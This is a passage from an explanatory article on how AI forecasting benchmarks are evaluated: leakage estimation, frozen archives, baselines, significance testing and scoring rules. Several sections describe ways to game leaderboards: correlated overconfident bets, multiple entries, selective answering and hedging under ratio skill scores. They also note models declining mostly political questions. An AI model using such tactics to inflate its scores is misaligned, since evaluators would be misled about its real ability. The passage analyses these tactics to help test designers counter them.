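The other is a control model whose training ended before all the questions resolved. Suppose the tested model's Brier score rises from 0.12 on questions that resolved before its cutoff to 0.18 on those that resolved after it, while the control's rises from 0.16 to 0.19 on the same questions. The control's rise of 0.03 reflects ageing knowledge and changes in difficulty. The tested model's rise is 0.03 larger. This difference is the estimated gain from leakage, so the model's adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The method works only if both models' scores would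 have changed by the same amount without leakage. Zhang and Stadie found an apparent leakage of 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as a control for a newer model, but no significant leakage with a better-matched control.

They also estimate how much partial memory is worth. If leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the remaining gap is (1 − w) times the honest one, and the squared error is (1 − w)² times as large. The gain is therefore

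honest squared error × w(2 − w).

For w = 0.5, a model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. In the opening example, the memory raised a 10% forecast to 55% and reduced the squared error from 0.81 to 0.2025. If the event hadn't happened, the same 75% reduction would have lowered the error by only 0.0075, from 0.01 to 0.0025.

Zhang and Stadie tested these ideas by planting leaks. They continued training two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents revealed the outcomes. The informed copy had no significant advantage on questions with no documents, but its advantage was 0.063 Brier points on questions with 64. Among the questions with 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains fairly well but overestimated the largest.

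On forecasting questions, they found one clear sign of leakage in a commercial model. When they compared the backtest of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time, they found a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its cutoff in December 2025. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, statistically insignificant jump of 0.034. They found no significant leakage in the other models they tested, but could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. The GPT-5.5 figure applies only at the cutoff and may include side effects of training, so researchers can't use it to correct all the model's earlier scores.

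The same method detected leakage on dated programming problems, where earlier research had documented contamination. GPT-4o's solve rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff relative to newer models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff.

### Frozen web archives

Researchers can prevent leaks through search by storing pages before the outcomes are known. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used an archive with about 10,100 pages for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025, which lets researchers test new systems on the same evidence without waiting for events. But a frozen archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026, still seemed to use later knowledge when it forecast from the archive.

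Other archives offer different degrees of protection:

- **Ranking.** Liptay and colleagues' search tool uses live Google rankings, which later events may affect. Wang and colleagues rank about 20 million stored news pages using only text from before the forecast date.
- **Dates.** *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has about 18.8 million news articles and uses the publisher's stated date where there is one. This could admit text that the publisher added later. Using the date on which a crawler saved the page is safer.
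- **Coverage.** *Hindcast* (2026) uses Reddit posts saved when their authors wrote them, which prevents later edits from leaking in but limits the evidence to what people discussed on Reddit.

Wang and colleagues also allow web searches, but a language model first checks each page for information from after the forecast date. This model is not given the question or the answer, so it cannot favour evidence for the correct answer. Searching the news archive alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement that models got from searching both the archive and the web. The archive cannot contain pages from after the forecast date, so most of the benefit of search in this test was probably legitimate.

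A clean archive still rewards routine predictions. In Liptay and colleagues' test, Grok 4.20 was the best-calibrated agent but had the worst Brier score, 0.165 against 0.131 for Claude Opus 4.6. They compare Grok to a meteorologist who always forecasts London's base rate for rain. The comparison is exaggerated, because the reported components of the Brier score imply that a constant forecast would have scored about 0.20. Grok improved on that by about 18% and Opus by about 34%.

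Clean tests also give different results for how good the models are. Tao and colleagues found that every model they tested on their recorded searches did worse than the market. Wang and colleagues found that six agents did about as well as the market on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. The second sample is small, and half of its 33 markets taken directly from Polymarket had each attracted less than about $10,400 in total bets, so their prices may have been easier to match.

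Xu, Tang and colleagues note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that nobody yet knows how closely results from archives agree with live results. Live tests also carry a risk, because someone can publish a false page for a system to find. Archives at least let researchers check afterwards what a system read.

### Betting on a hidden common cause

Researchers have measured leakage directly, but the case that AI forecasters game benchmarks rests more on theory and human contests. Paleka and colleagues show how a bold bet can beat an honest forecast even under a proper scoring rule, because the answers to many questions may depend on a single event. The result of the 2024 US election, for example, would affect questions about student loans, trade and foreign policy. Before the election, a forecaster could assume that one candidate would win and answer every question accordingly.

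Their simplified example starts with the flip of a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every coin in the test has a 2/3 chance of heads. If it lands tails, that chance is 1/3. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so the honest forecast for each flip is 1/2. The table shows the expected log score per flip. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better.

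| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin is heads | Hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A proper scoring rule guarantees the honest forecaster the best average score. But whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the two gamblers has a better expected score. If the test has many flips and the prize goes only to the top entry, the honest forecaster will almost never win. Anyone who picks the winner for future use will then probably get an overconfident forecaster.

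The winner of one forecasting contest in 2022 played this way, writing, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning", and preferred answers that few competitors were giving. Paleka and colleagues do not know whether language models do anything similar, and they note that current models may be too inconsistent to answer many questions as if one event were certain.

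A single large test may not expose the gamble, because all its questions can depend on the same event. Testing in several separate periods is better, because a gambler with an even chance of being right about the main event in each of three periods has only a one-in-eight chance of being right in all three.

### Many entries and chosen questions

A developer who can enter two systems can have one forecast 2/3 and the other 1/3, which avoids having to guess the hidden coin. With 100 flips, the system with the right forecast beats the honest forecaster about 96% of the time. The developer can then advertise the better-scoring system without disclosing the other.

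Entering many systems can also improve a developer's best score, even without deliberate bets. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good systems, and luck makes each one's average Brier score vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best score will look about 0.019 better than the system deserves. Systems from one developer usually make similar errors, so the effect would often be smaller. Frozen archives make repeated entry easier because a developer can run as many versions as the budget allows and see every score immediately. None of the studies discussed here shows that a leading AI forecaster got its position this way, but readers can't rule it out when a leaderboard doesn't report failed attempts. Testing the chosen system once on new questions would remove the advantage. Metaculus does this by choosing its bot team using questions outside the comparison.

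Choosing which questions to answer can have a larger effect. In the earlier example of 90 rare questions and 10 even ones, a forecaster who states the correct base rates scores 0.0426. The same forecaster could cut that score by more than half, to 0.0196, by skipping the 10 even questions, without knowing anything more.

Selective answering already occurs, though not necessarily as a strategy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, most of them political, in Wang and colleagues' test, which scored each system only on the questions it answered. It would be fairer to compare systems only on questions they all answered.

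Test makers can also select questions in ways that favour some systems. Wang and colleagues criticise *Hindcast* for keeping only markets where Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that later won. This filter removes cases where most people were wrong, so a system that just adopts the majority view on Reddit would do well on the remaining questions. Nobody could apply the same filter to future questions, because it uses the outcome.

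### Skill scores that reward hedging

Dividing by a baseline's score can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose a baseline gives an event a 10% chance, while a forecaster has good reason to believe the chance is 30%. If the benchmark calculates skill separately for each question, the forecaster's expected skill is as follows.

| Forecast | Skill if the event happens | Skill if it does not | Expected skill |
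|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.40 | −8.00 | −5.48 |
| 10% (same as baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −0.22 | 0.9975 | 0.63 |

The honest forecast scores very badly because the baseline's error is tiny when the event doesn't happen, and dividing by it magnifies any excess error. The forecaster's best strategy is to claim that the event is almost impossible, despite thinking it is more likely than usual.

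In 1973, Allan Murphy found that the benefit of this kind of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, if forecasters calculate one Brier skill score from the total errors. The benefit doesn't shrink this way if they average a separate ratio for each question. ForecastBench subtracts a question's difficulty instead of dividing by it, which avoids the problem because subtracting something the forecaster can't influence doesn't change which forecast is best.

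Incorrect answer keys are another reason to avoid extreme forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 but 5% of the recorded answers are wrong. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities would then improve their expected log score by about 0.005 per question if they never went below 9% or above 91%. The log score is still proper for predicting the recorded answer. With 5% of answers reversed, an event with a true chance of 1% has a 5.9% chance of being recorded as "yes", so somewhat less extreme forecasts are correct if the task is to match the answer key.

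### Learning the benchmark's own base rates

Training on a benchmark's past questions can teach a model how often each type resolves "yes". On ForecastBench, it could learn how rarely swimmers lose their world records. Knowing these rates is useful for questions of the same type, but it becomes a problem when developers present the higher score as evidence of better judgement about events in general.

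Zhang and Stadie observed this effect by accident in their experiment with planted leaks. Because 83% of the outcomes in the training documents were "no", the informed copy of the model also learned to lean towards "no". This hardly affected its scores on questions from before the artificial cutoff but lowered its scores on later ones. The lean therefore accounted for part of the jump they measured at the cutoff, and a researcher who didn't know about it would have attributed that part to memorised answers.

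Training can also teach a model about specific events. A model that has learned who won an election has a large advantage when asked who would win the earlier primary, even if that question never appeared in its training. Paleka and colleagues point out that sorting the training questions by date doesn't fully solve this, because the model then practises forecasting only a short time ahead.

A learned base rate can hurt a model's score when the questions change. In Wang and colleagues' Polymarket set, 22% of the answers are "yes", so a model that always forecast 22% would have a Brier score of about 0.17. On their 287-question set, where 62% of the answers are "yes", the same forecast would score 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

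## What is a matched baseline, and how is one built?

A matched baseline answers the same cases as the system and is scored on the same metric. It uses the same routine information but no insight into any particular case. Because base rates differ between question sets, a baseline is only informative about the test it was built for.

The condition about cases is easy to break. Huang and colleagues met it by dividing each model's error by the no-change forecast's error on the same households. Many time-series researchers instead use a measure called MASE. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), for example, defines it as the model's error in the test period divided by the average year-on-year change in the training period. Suppose a shop's monthly sales differed from the previous year's by an average of 100 units during training and 50 during the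 test. Repeating last year's figure has a MASE of 0.5. A model with a MASE of 0.7 has a test error 40% larger than that rule's, although it appears to beat the rule by 30%.

The metric determines which simple answer is best. The average minimises squared error, while the median minimises absolute error. The 72-year-old in HouseholdBench had one quarter of unusually high spending. The average of her previous three quarters would have missed her latest spending by $4,851, and the median would have missed it by $297. HouseholdBench scores absolute error, so a baseline that used averages would be too easy to beat.

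Routine information has to come from before the test. Hamill and Juras note that forecasters should ideally calculate climate averages from independent data, but commonly use the test's own outcomes, which gives the baseline information that wasn't available beforehand. For a class of n questions with a true base rate of b, the expected Brier score is b(1 − b)(1 − 1/n) if the baseline predicts the rate observed in the test, and b(1 − b)(1 + 1/n) if it predicts the rate from n earlier questions. With a base rate of 50%, these scores are 0.225 and 0.275 for 10 questions, but nearly equal for 1,000.

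The ban on case-specific insight is the hardest condition to apply, because someone must decide which facts about a case are routine.

### From 50% to the market price

The table lists common baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest. In each row, the system has to win by more than chance would explain.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a system shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | Nothing | It knows something, perhaps only that most events don't happen |
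| Pooled rate | How often "yes" occurs overall | It can tell some questions apart, perhaps only by type |
| Reference-class rate | How often "yes" occurs for each type | It knows something that the chosen classes leave out |
| No-change forecast | The latest value | It can predict some changes, perhaps only a return to normal after an extreme value |
| The unit's own average | One person's or place's history | It can predict when that person or place will differ from usual |
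| Small trained model | Patterns in past cases with the same information | It finds something the small model missed |
| Answer or price in the prompt | Other people's judgement of this case | It improves on what it was given |

The supplied price breaks the fourth condition, but it still belongs in the comparison whenever a system has seen it.

Researchers often use baselines that aren't matched closely enough. DeMasi and colleagues found that about 77% of studies on monitoring mental wellbeing compared their algorithms with a population baseline instead of each patient's own average. They propose reporting "user lift", the error of a person's own average minus the model's error, for every participant, because a positive average lift could hide many people for whom the model is less accurate than their own average. *An example of how false conclusions could be made* (2017) found that personal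 baselines were more accurate on average than population baselines for 73 people's mood reports, but describes even personal baselines as too simple to show that an algorithm is useful.

The ranking of the baselines can change with the data. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992), Allan Murphy considered blending two of these baselines for weather forecasts. Suppose a quantity has a stable average and consecutive values have a correlation of r. The best blend is r × the last value + (1 − r) × the average. The table gives the mean squared errors as multiples of the quantity's variance.

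| Correlation r | Average, 1 | No change, 2(1 − r) | Blend, 1 − r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

When r = 0.5, a model with an error of 0.80 beats both the average and the no-change forecast by 20%. But it does worse than a blend of the two that anyone could calculate from past data, so its score is not evidence of insight into what will happen next.

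Another useful baseline for a complicated system is the same system with a part removed. Xu and colleagues cite a study that removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. Even if those systems had beaten every baseline in the table, the language model would not have been the reason.

### A gap of 0.004 on 300 questions

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.060 on 300 questions. A baseline that predicts each question's reference-class rate scores 0.064, and the market price supplied in the prompt scores 0.058. The model's skill is 76% relative to always predicting 50%, 6% relative to the class rates and −3% relative to the price.

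To find out whether the 6% could be luck, subtract the model's squared error from the baseline's on each question. The average of these 300 differences is 0.004. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.08. The standard error of the average, which measures how much it would vary between sets of 300 such questions, is then

0.08/√300 = 0.0046.

The gap is less than one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.013. The model may be slightly worse than the class rates, or its true advantage may be three times the observed one. If the differences from the price vary as much, the price's lead of 0.002 could also easily be due to chance.

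A gap of 0.004 equals two standard errors when a test has (2 × 0.08/0.004)² = 1,600 questions. If the model's true advantage is 0.004, a test that size has only about an even chance of finding a gap at least that large, because the observed gap varies around the true one. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,100 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating in advance whether a test is large enough for its purpose.

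The calculation compares the two forecasters question by question, which removes much of the noise. If a surprising event makes both forecasts badly wrong, their scores on that question may differ only slightly. The original benchmark paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), gives the example of a model that beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. Because the difference never varies, a paired test detects it however much the models' separate scores vary.

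Suppose both forecasters' squared errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.14. If the researchers treated the two scores as unrelated, they would get a standard error of 0.0114 for the difference and would need 9,800 questions instead of 1,600. When two forecasters' errors have equal spread and a correlation of ρ, the paired standard error is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of a single score. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.969 between two models of video-game matches, so its paired standard error was about a quarter of that of either score.

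*AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses resampling for the same purpose. It shifts the question-level differences so that their average is zero, draws 10,000 random samples from them, and checks how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed.

Researchers can also estimate the noise before any question resolves. *Who has the best probabilities?* shows that if two sets of forecasts on N questions typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. With 100 questions and forecasts that differ by 0.1, that limit is 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 is at least two standard deviations and unlikely to be due to chance.

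Its author, the mathematician Niall MacKay, won by 0.002 in a department tournament to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. The runner-up had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so the result is weak evidence that MacKay could beat the bookmakers.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that its tests also assume independence, though it expects its variety of topics to limit the problem. Suppose the 300 questions cover 60 events, with five questions each, and the differences within an event have a correlation of 0.5. The variance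 of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error rises to 0.008, and the number of questions needed rises from 1,600 to 4,800.

### Averaging relative errors

A relative error is a model's error divided by a baseline's. It allows comparison across tasks with different units, such as dollars and degrees. But *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that the result depends on how good the baseline is on each series, because a large baseline error makes the model's error look small.

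How researchers combine the ratios can matter just as much. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the course of AI training runs, gives an example with two runs. The baseline's error is 0.20 on both, and the model's errors are 0.05 and 0.30. Dividing the model's total error by the baseline's gives 0.35/0.40 = 0.875, an improvement of 12.5%. The paper's skill score instead uses the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, which gives an improvement of 39%. The 12.5% is more relevant to someone for whom every unit of error does equal harm. The 39% describes typical proportional improvement and is strongly influenced by the one very good prediction.

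*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, also uses geometric means. It reports the skill of every model relative to every other, with confidence intervals, so readers can choose their own baseline. *t₀* (2026) describes the benchmark's rules for failures and contamination. A task on which a model fails counts as a tie with the seasonal no-change forecast. If a model's training data included a task's dataset, the benchmark substitutes the score of another model, Chronos-Bolt. This substitution lowered the *t₀* model's skill from 42.9% to 42.2%.

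Averaging skill over reference classes involves a similar choice. Hamill and Juras propose two ways to stop differences between classes from creating false skill. One compares the forecaster's total error with the total error from predicting each class's base rate. The other calculates skill within each class and averages the results, weighted by the number of cases in each class.

| Forecaster | Skill from total errors | Average of the classes' skills |
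|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the 10 even questions, base rate on the rest | 59% | 10% |
| Perfect on the 90 rare questions, base rate on the rest | 41% | 90% |

Both methods correctly give zero to someone who only states the class rates, but they rank these forecasters differently. Benchmark designers should therefore state which method they use, and preferably report each class separately.

### Simple baseline strength

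In October 2026, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, used Claude Opus 5 to build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from published deep-learning studies. The studies had appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, the researchers calculated

simple baseline strength = (simple baseline's score − trivial predictor's score) / (deep-learning model's score − trivial predictor's score).

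The trivial predictor is a constant or a fixed rule, such as always choosing the most common class. A strength of 0% means the simple baseline is no better than this rule, and 100% means it performs as well as the deep-learning model. The median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published model.

The ratio depends on the choice of trivial predictor, even when the model and the class-rate baseline stay the same. In the 300-question example, the class rates have a strength of (0.250 − 0.064)/(0.250 − 0.060) = 98% if the trivial predictor always predicts 50%. If it predicts the pooled rate instead, it scores 0.070, and their strength falls to (0.070 − 0.064)/(0.070 − 0.060) = 60%.

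"Simple" also covered a wide range of methods. Claude could train neural networks, though it had no pretrained models and each program could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a neural network toolkit, and 85 used boosted decision trees. A strength of 95% suggests that much of the published accuracy did not require the new method. It doesn't mean that the published model had learned only what usually happens, because these baselines can also learn a great deal about individual cases.

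Several features of the study could have affected the strengths. The instructions often stated the published score, which gave Claude a target. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published results instead of rerunning the original models, and could include only studies with public data. Another 23 attempts produced no score, and counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6%. The six tasks with strengths below 50% all involved raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates, though Claude did well on other tasks with similar inputs.

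Claude may have seen some of the papers in training, but memory probably explains little of the result. In a separate test on nine tasks, the median strength was 88% with the full paper and data, 82% without the paper's text, and 17% without the training data.

### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the ranking unchanged

Some benchmarks subtract a baseline's score from every system's score. If systems A and B answer the same N questions, A's adjusted score is

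(1/N) × Σ (A's score − baseline's score) = A's average − baseline's average.

B's adjusted score subtracts the same amount. The gap between them is therefore

(A's average − baseline's average) − (B's average − baseline's average) = A's average − B's average.

Subtracting the same baseline average from two systems' average scores doesn't change their order, whatever the baseline is, and neither does dividing by it. A leaderboard that shows each system's margin over the market price therefore ranks systems in the same order as their raw Brier scores, and any advantage from copying the price remains.

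Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Subtraction did make the scores easier to interpret. In July 2024, all 130 model configurations did worse than the market price, which had a Brier score of 0.069. The best configuration scored 0.100, which looks good without that comparison.

The ranking can change when systems answer different questions. Superforecasters in the July 2024 round chose how many questions to answer, and two of the 23 in the analysis show the effect.

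| Forecaster | Brier score (rank) | Price's score on the same questions | Margin over the price (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F04 | 0.050 (4th) | 0.053 | 0.003 (20th) |
| F15 | 0.100 (15th) | 0.171 | 0.071 (1st) |

F04's questions were much easier for the market. Subtracting the price corrects for this, but it can reward forecasters for answering only when they expect the price to be wrong. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) instead compares each forecast with the average of everyone who answered the same question. It scales the result by how much their scores varied, but notes that no single adjustment is clearly best.

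A system's margin over the baseline also doesn't show whether its forecasts contain information the baseline lacks. Suppose the price typically misses the true probability by 0.10 and a model misses it by 0.15, with unrelated errors. Their expected penalties under the Brier score are 0.010 and 0.0225, so the model does worse. But the average of the two forecasts has an expected penalty of (0.010 + 0.0225)/4, or about 0.008, which is lower than the price's penalty alone.

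Vaticinus Research measured this kind of contribution by predicting outcomes first from the price alone, then from the price and a forecast together. After a correction for small samples, adding a language model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1% in relative terms, compared with about 9.5% for a superforecaster's forecast. The superforecaster figure comes from a single round with about 28 questions per person, too few to check it on held-out questions. ForecastBench itself ran most of the language models, so the result may not apply to systems with better research tools. Vaticinus Research also develops its own forecasting systems.

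### Which reference class?

The choice of reference class can decide whether a model appears to beat its baseline. Suppose that in the invented benchmark of 1,000 shops, 36 of the 60 closures are among 200 new shops and the other 24 are among 800 older ones. Predicting the pooled rate of 6% for every shop gives a Brier score of 0.0564. Predicting 18% for new shops and 3% for older ones lowers it to 0.0528. A model that scores 0.0540 beats the first baseline but loses to the second, although both use correct rates.

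Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such rates the reference-class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main interpretations of probability each have their own version of it, including those that define probability as a frequency or as a degree of belief. A benchmark maker therefore can't settle which class to use by redefining probability.

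A narrower class has fewer past cases from which to estimate its rate, so it isn't always a better baseline. Suppose a class with a 10% rate consists of two equally common groups with rates of 8% and 12%. Knowing these rates exactly would lower the Brier score by only 0.02² = 0.0004. With m past cases in each group, estimating two rates instead of one adds about 0.045/m to the score. Splitting the class therefore lowers the score only when m is more than about 110. With 20 cases per group, the broader class would usually make a stronger baseline.

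A benchmark maker can choose the classes by testing them on older questions, then fix them before seeing any results. Reporting results for two or three reasonable choices would also show whether the conclusion depends on the class. If a model beats the pooled rate but not the rate for shops of the same age, its advantage probably comes from taking age into account.

### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

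A researcher can make almost any system look good by neglecting the baseline. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* calls this "weak comparator" bias and recommends comparing new systems with the best current method as well as with simple guesses. It cites a review of proposed improvements to the Framingham score, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack. Most of these proposals had flaws that cast doubt on the claimed improvement.

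A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by trying many baselines and reporting the best, which benefits from luck just as entering many systems does. In the 300-question example, the best of 20 equally good baselines could look about 0.009 better than it is, more than twice the model's lead of 0.004. Choosing the baseline on separate data removes this advantage, and tuning the model and baseline with similar effort makes the comparison fairer.

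Even an honestly chosen baseline can be too strong for the question. In HouseholdBench, XGBoost learned from past answers how age, income and past spending relate to later spending. A language model that loses to it may still know a lot about how households differ. Similarly, losing to a linear model trained on another cell line is much weaker evidence against a gene model than losing to the average effect, which ignores the gene in question.

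The right baseline depends on the claim. Class rates or a unit's own average can test whether a model does more than predict what usually happens. Someone deciding whether to buy the model should compare it with the best affordable alternative, however simple or sophisticated that alternative is.

### How much is left to predict?

As in the osteoporosis simulation, even a perfect forecaster may barely beat the base rate. The Brier score gives a simple formula for this ceiling. If q is the best probability that anyone could give each event with the available information, and b is the base rate, then

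highest expected skill over the base rate = variance of q / b(1 − b).

| Events with a 10% base rate | Highest expected skill |
|---|---|
| Every event has a 10% chance | 0% |
| Half have a 5% chance, half 15% | 2.8% |
| Half have no chance, half 20% | 11% |
| A tenth are certain, the rest impossible | 100% |

The ceiling depends on what a forecaster can find out, so better information can raise it. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) derives a similar limit for the log score. When the available information is only weakly related to the outcome, even an ideal forecast is close to the base rate, and a more complex model cannot help.

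Nobody can observe q directly, so forecasters disagree about how high the ceiling is for world events. Daniel Reeves argued in 2026 that human forecasters may already be near it. He pointed to a 2010 study he had co-authored, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

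Part of the disagreement is about the metric. The 3% and 6% refer to root-mean-squared error. In squared error, on which the Brier score is based, they become about 6% and 12%. Alexander also compares the markets' gain in sports with the gain from adding the teams' win-loss records to a model that used only which team was at home. The records reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much.

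Reeves and his co-authors anticipated the objection that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, so they looked separately at American football games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. The error was 15.1 for the home-advantage model, 13.5 for the model with team records, and 13.0 and 13.2 for two betting markets. Even in these uneven games, the model with team records achieved most of the markets' improvement over the home-advantage model.

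Alexander's other main argument is that world events are more predictable than sports. Professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on always saying 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. But always saying 50% is a weak baseline, and it inflates the improvement on questions with uneven base rates. If a third of the questions resolve "yes", as in FutureEval's spring tournament, always saying 33% already gains 0.03. Predicting the base rate for each type of question would probably gain more. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much more case-specific insight people have about world events than about sports.

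To estimate how far AI might go, Alexander imagines that its eventual lead over top humans will match one of three past advances. For each, he estimates the average probability such an AI would give to events that a market of skilled forecasters put at 50% and that then happened. If the AI is well calibrated, each estimate implies its skill relative to the market price. For an average of 54%, the variance of the AI's forecasts is 0.5 × 0.54 − 0.5² = 0.02, and its skill is 0.02/0.25 = 8%.

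| Past advance that AI's lead would match | Average forecast for events that happen | Implied skill over the price |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 54% | 8% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a leading team | 56% | 12% |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 62% | 24% |

Alexander describes the figures as partly back-of-the-envelope, and AI may not follow any of these precedents. Present results don't show which estimate is closest, because the 95% interval for Cassi's skill relative to the newer market prices on ForecastBench is wide enough to include all three. Those prices also came partly from small markets and forecasting sites, which may be easier to beat than the market of skilled forecasters that Alexander had in mind.

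## Should a test count only the cases where the usual thing did not happen?

A matched baseline measures how much a system improves on routine predictions, but it leaves the ordinary cases in the test. A more drastic remedy is to score only the exceptions, so that a rule that always gives the usual answer scores zero. But a system could then get a perfect score by always predicting the exception, which requires no more information about each case than always predicting the usual outcome.

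### When exceptions matter most

Suppose heavy rain falls upstream of a town on 100 of 1,000 days, and each of those days has a 40% chance of a flood. The other 900 days have a 1% chance each, so there are about 49 floods in all. Putting up barriers for a day costs 1 unit and prevents all damage, while a flood without barriers costs 10 units. The barriers are worth putting up when the chance of a flood is above 10%.

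A constant forecast of 4.9% has a Brier score of 0.047. With that forecast, the town never puts up barriers and pays 490 for flood damage. A forecaster who states each day's true chance scores 0.033, which is only 0.014 better, but cuts the town's costs by more than half, to 190. The town pays 100 for barriers on the 100 rainy days and 90 for damage from nine unprotected floods on the other days.

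Routine predictions can also fail when conditions change. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 2000, a rate of about 4% a year. The top forecasters mentioned earlier gave AI a 5% chance of solving one in 2026, shortly before it did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) asked 339 experts a broader question: how likely was AI to solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040? The median answer was 60%. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15) = 0.06), only slightly higher than the top forecasters' 5%.

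Both forecasts were close to the historical rate, although AI was improving quickly at mathematics. Alexander acknowledges that some experts don't think such misses point to a wider problem. A list of failures can't settle this without a count of the correct forecasts.

Weather records provide many more cases. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared AI models trained on past weather with HRES, a leading physics-based model. They defined a record as a value beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records by this definition, though many came from neighbouring places in the same heatwave.

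Most of the AI models predicted temperature more accurately than HRES over all cases. That average hid a weakness on record-breaking temperatures, where HRES beat every AI model at almost all lead times. The AI models underestimated the heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' predictions are implicitly capped near the most extreme values in their training data.

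### Base rates are knowledge too

Base rates are still useful, and people who ignore them can make large mistakes. Suppose a bank's filter flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 2% of honest ones, and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Of 100,000 payments, the filter flags 90 fraudulent ones and 1,998 honest ones, so only 4.3% of flagged payments are fraudulent. Someone who ignores the base rate might assume the figure is about 90% and block the accounts of many honest customers.

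Language models can also do badly for lack of a base rate. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, a study led by the Forecasting Research Institute, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They had the computer play eight games to turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. They took the share of these continuations in which an event occurred as its probability. They could then score a forecast by its squared distance from that probability, instead of from a single outcome that might have been due to luck.

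The models read a report on each game at turn 60 and answered 750 questions about events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. Using the frequency of similar events in the other games as the forecast gave an average squared error of 0.074, compared with 0.103 for the best model. The models hadn't seen the other games, so they lacked the information behind these base rates. Still, anyone who relied on the models without looking up the base rates would have got worse forecasts. In a simulated city, where events may be easier to predict from the report, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate on such questions.

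### The forecaster's dilemma

A test that counts only exceptions discards useful knowledge and also rewards alarmism. Someone who says every day that the river has a 90% chance of flooding will look like an expert on the days when it floods. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, and the cost to the town.

| Forecaster | All 1,000 days | The 49 flood days | The 100 rainy days | Cost to the town |
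|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, states each day's true chance | 0.033 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 190 |
| Always 4.9% | 0.047 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 490 |
| Alarmist, always 90% | 0.771 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1,000 |

If the test counts only flood days, the alarmist wins easily. But if the town followed the alarmist's advice, it would put up barriers every day and spend more than twice as much as it would with no useful forecast.

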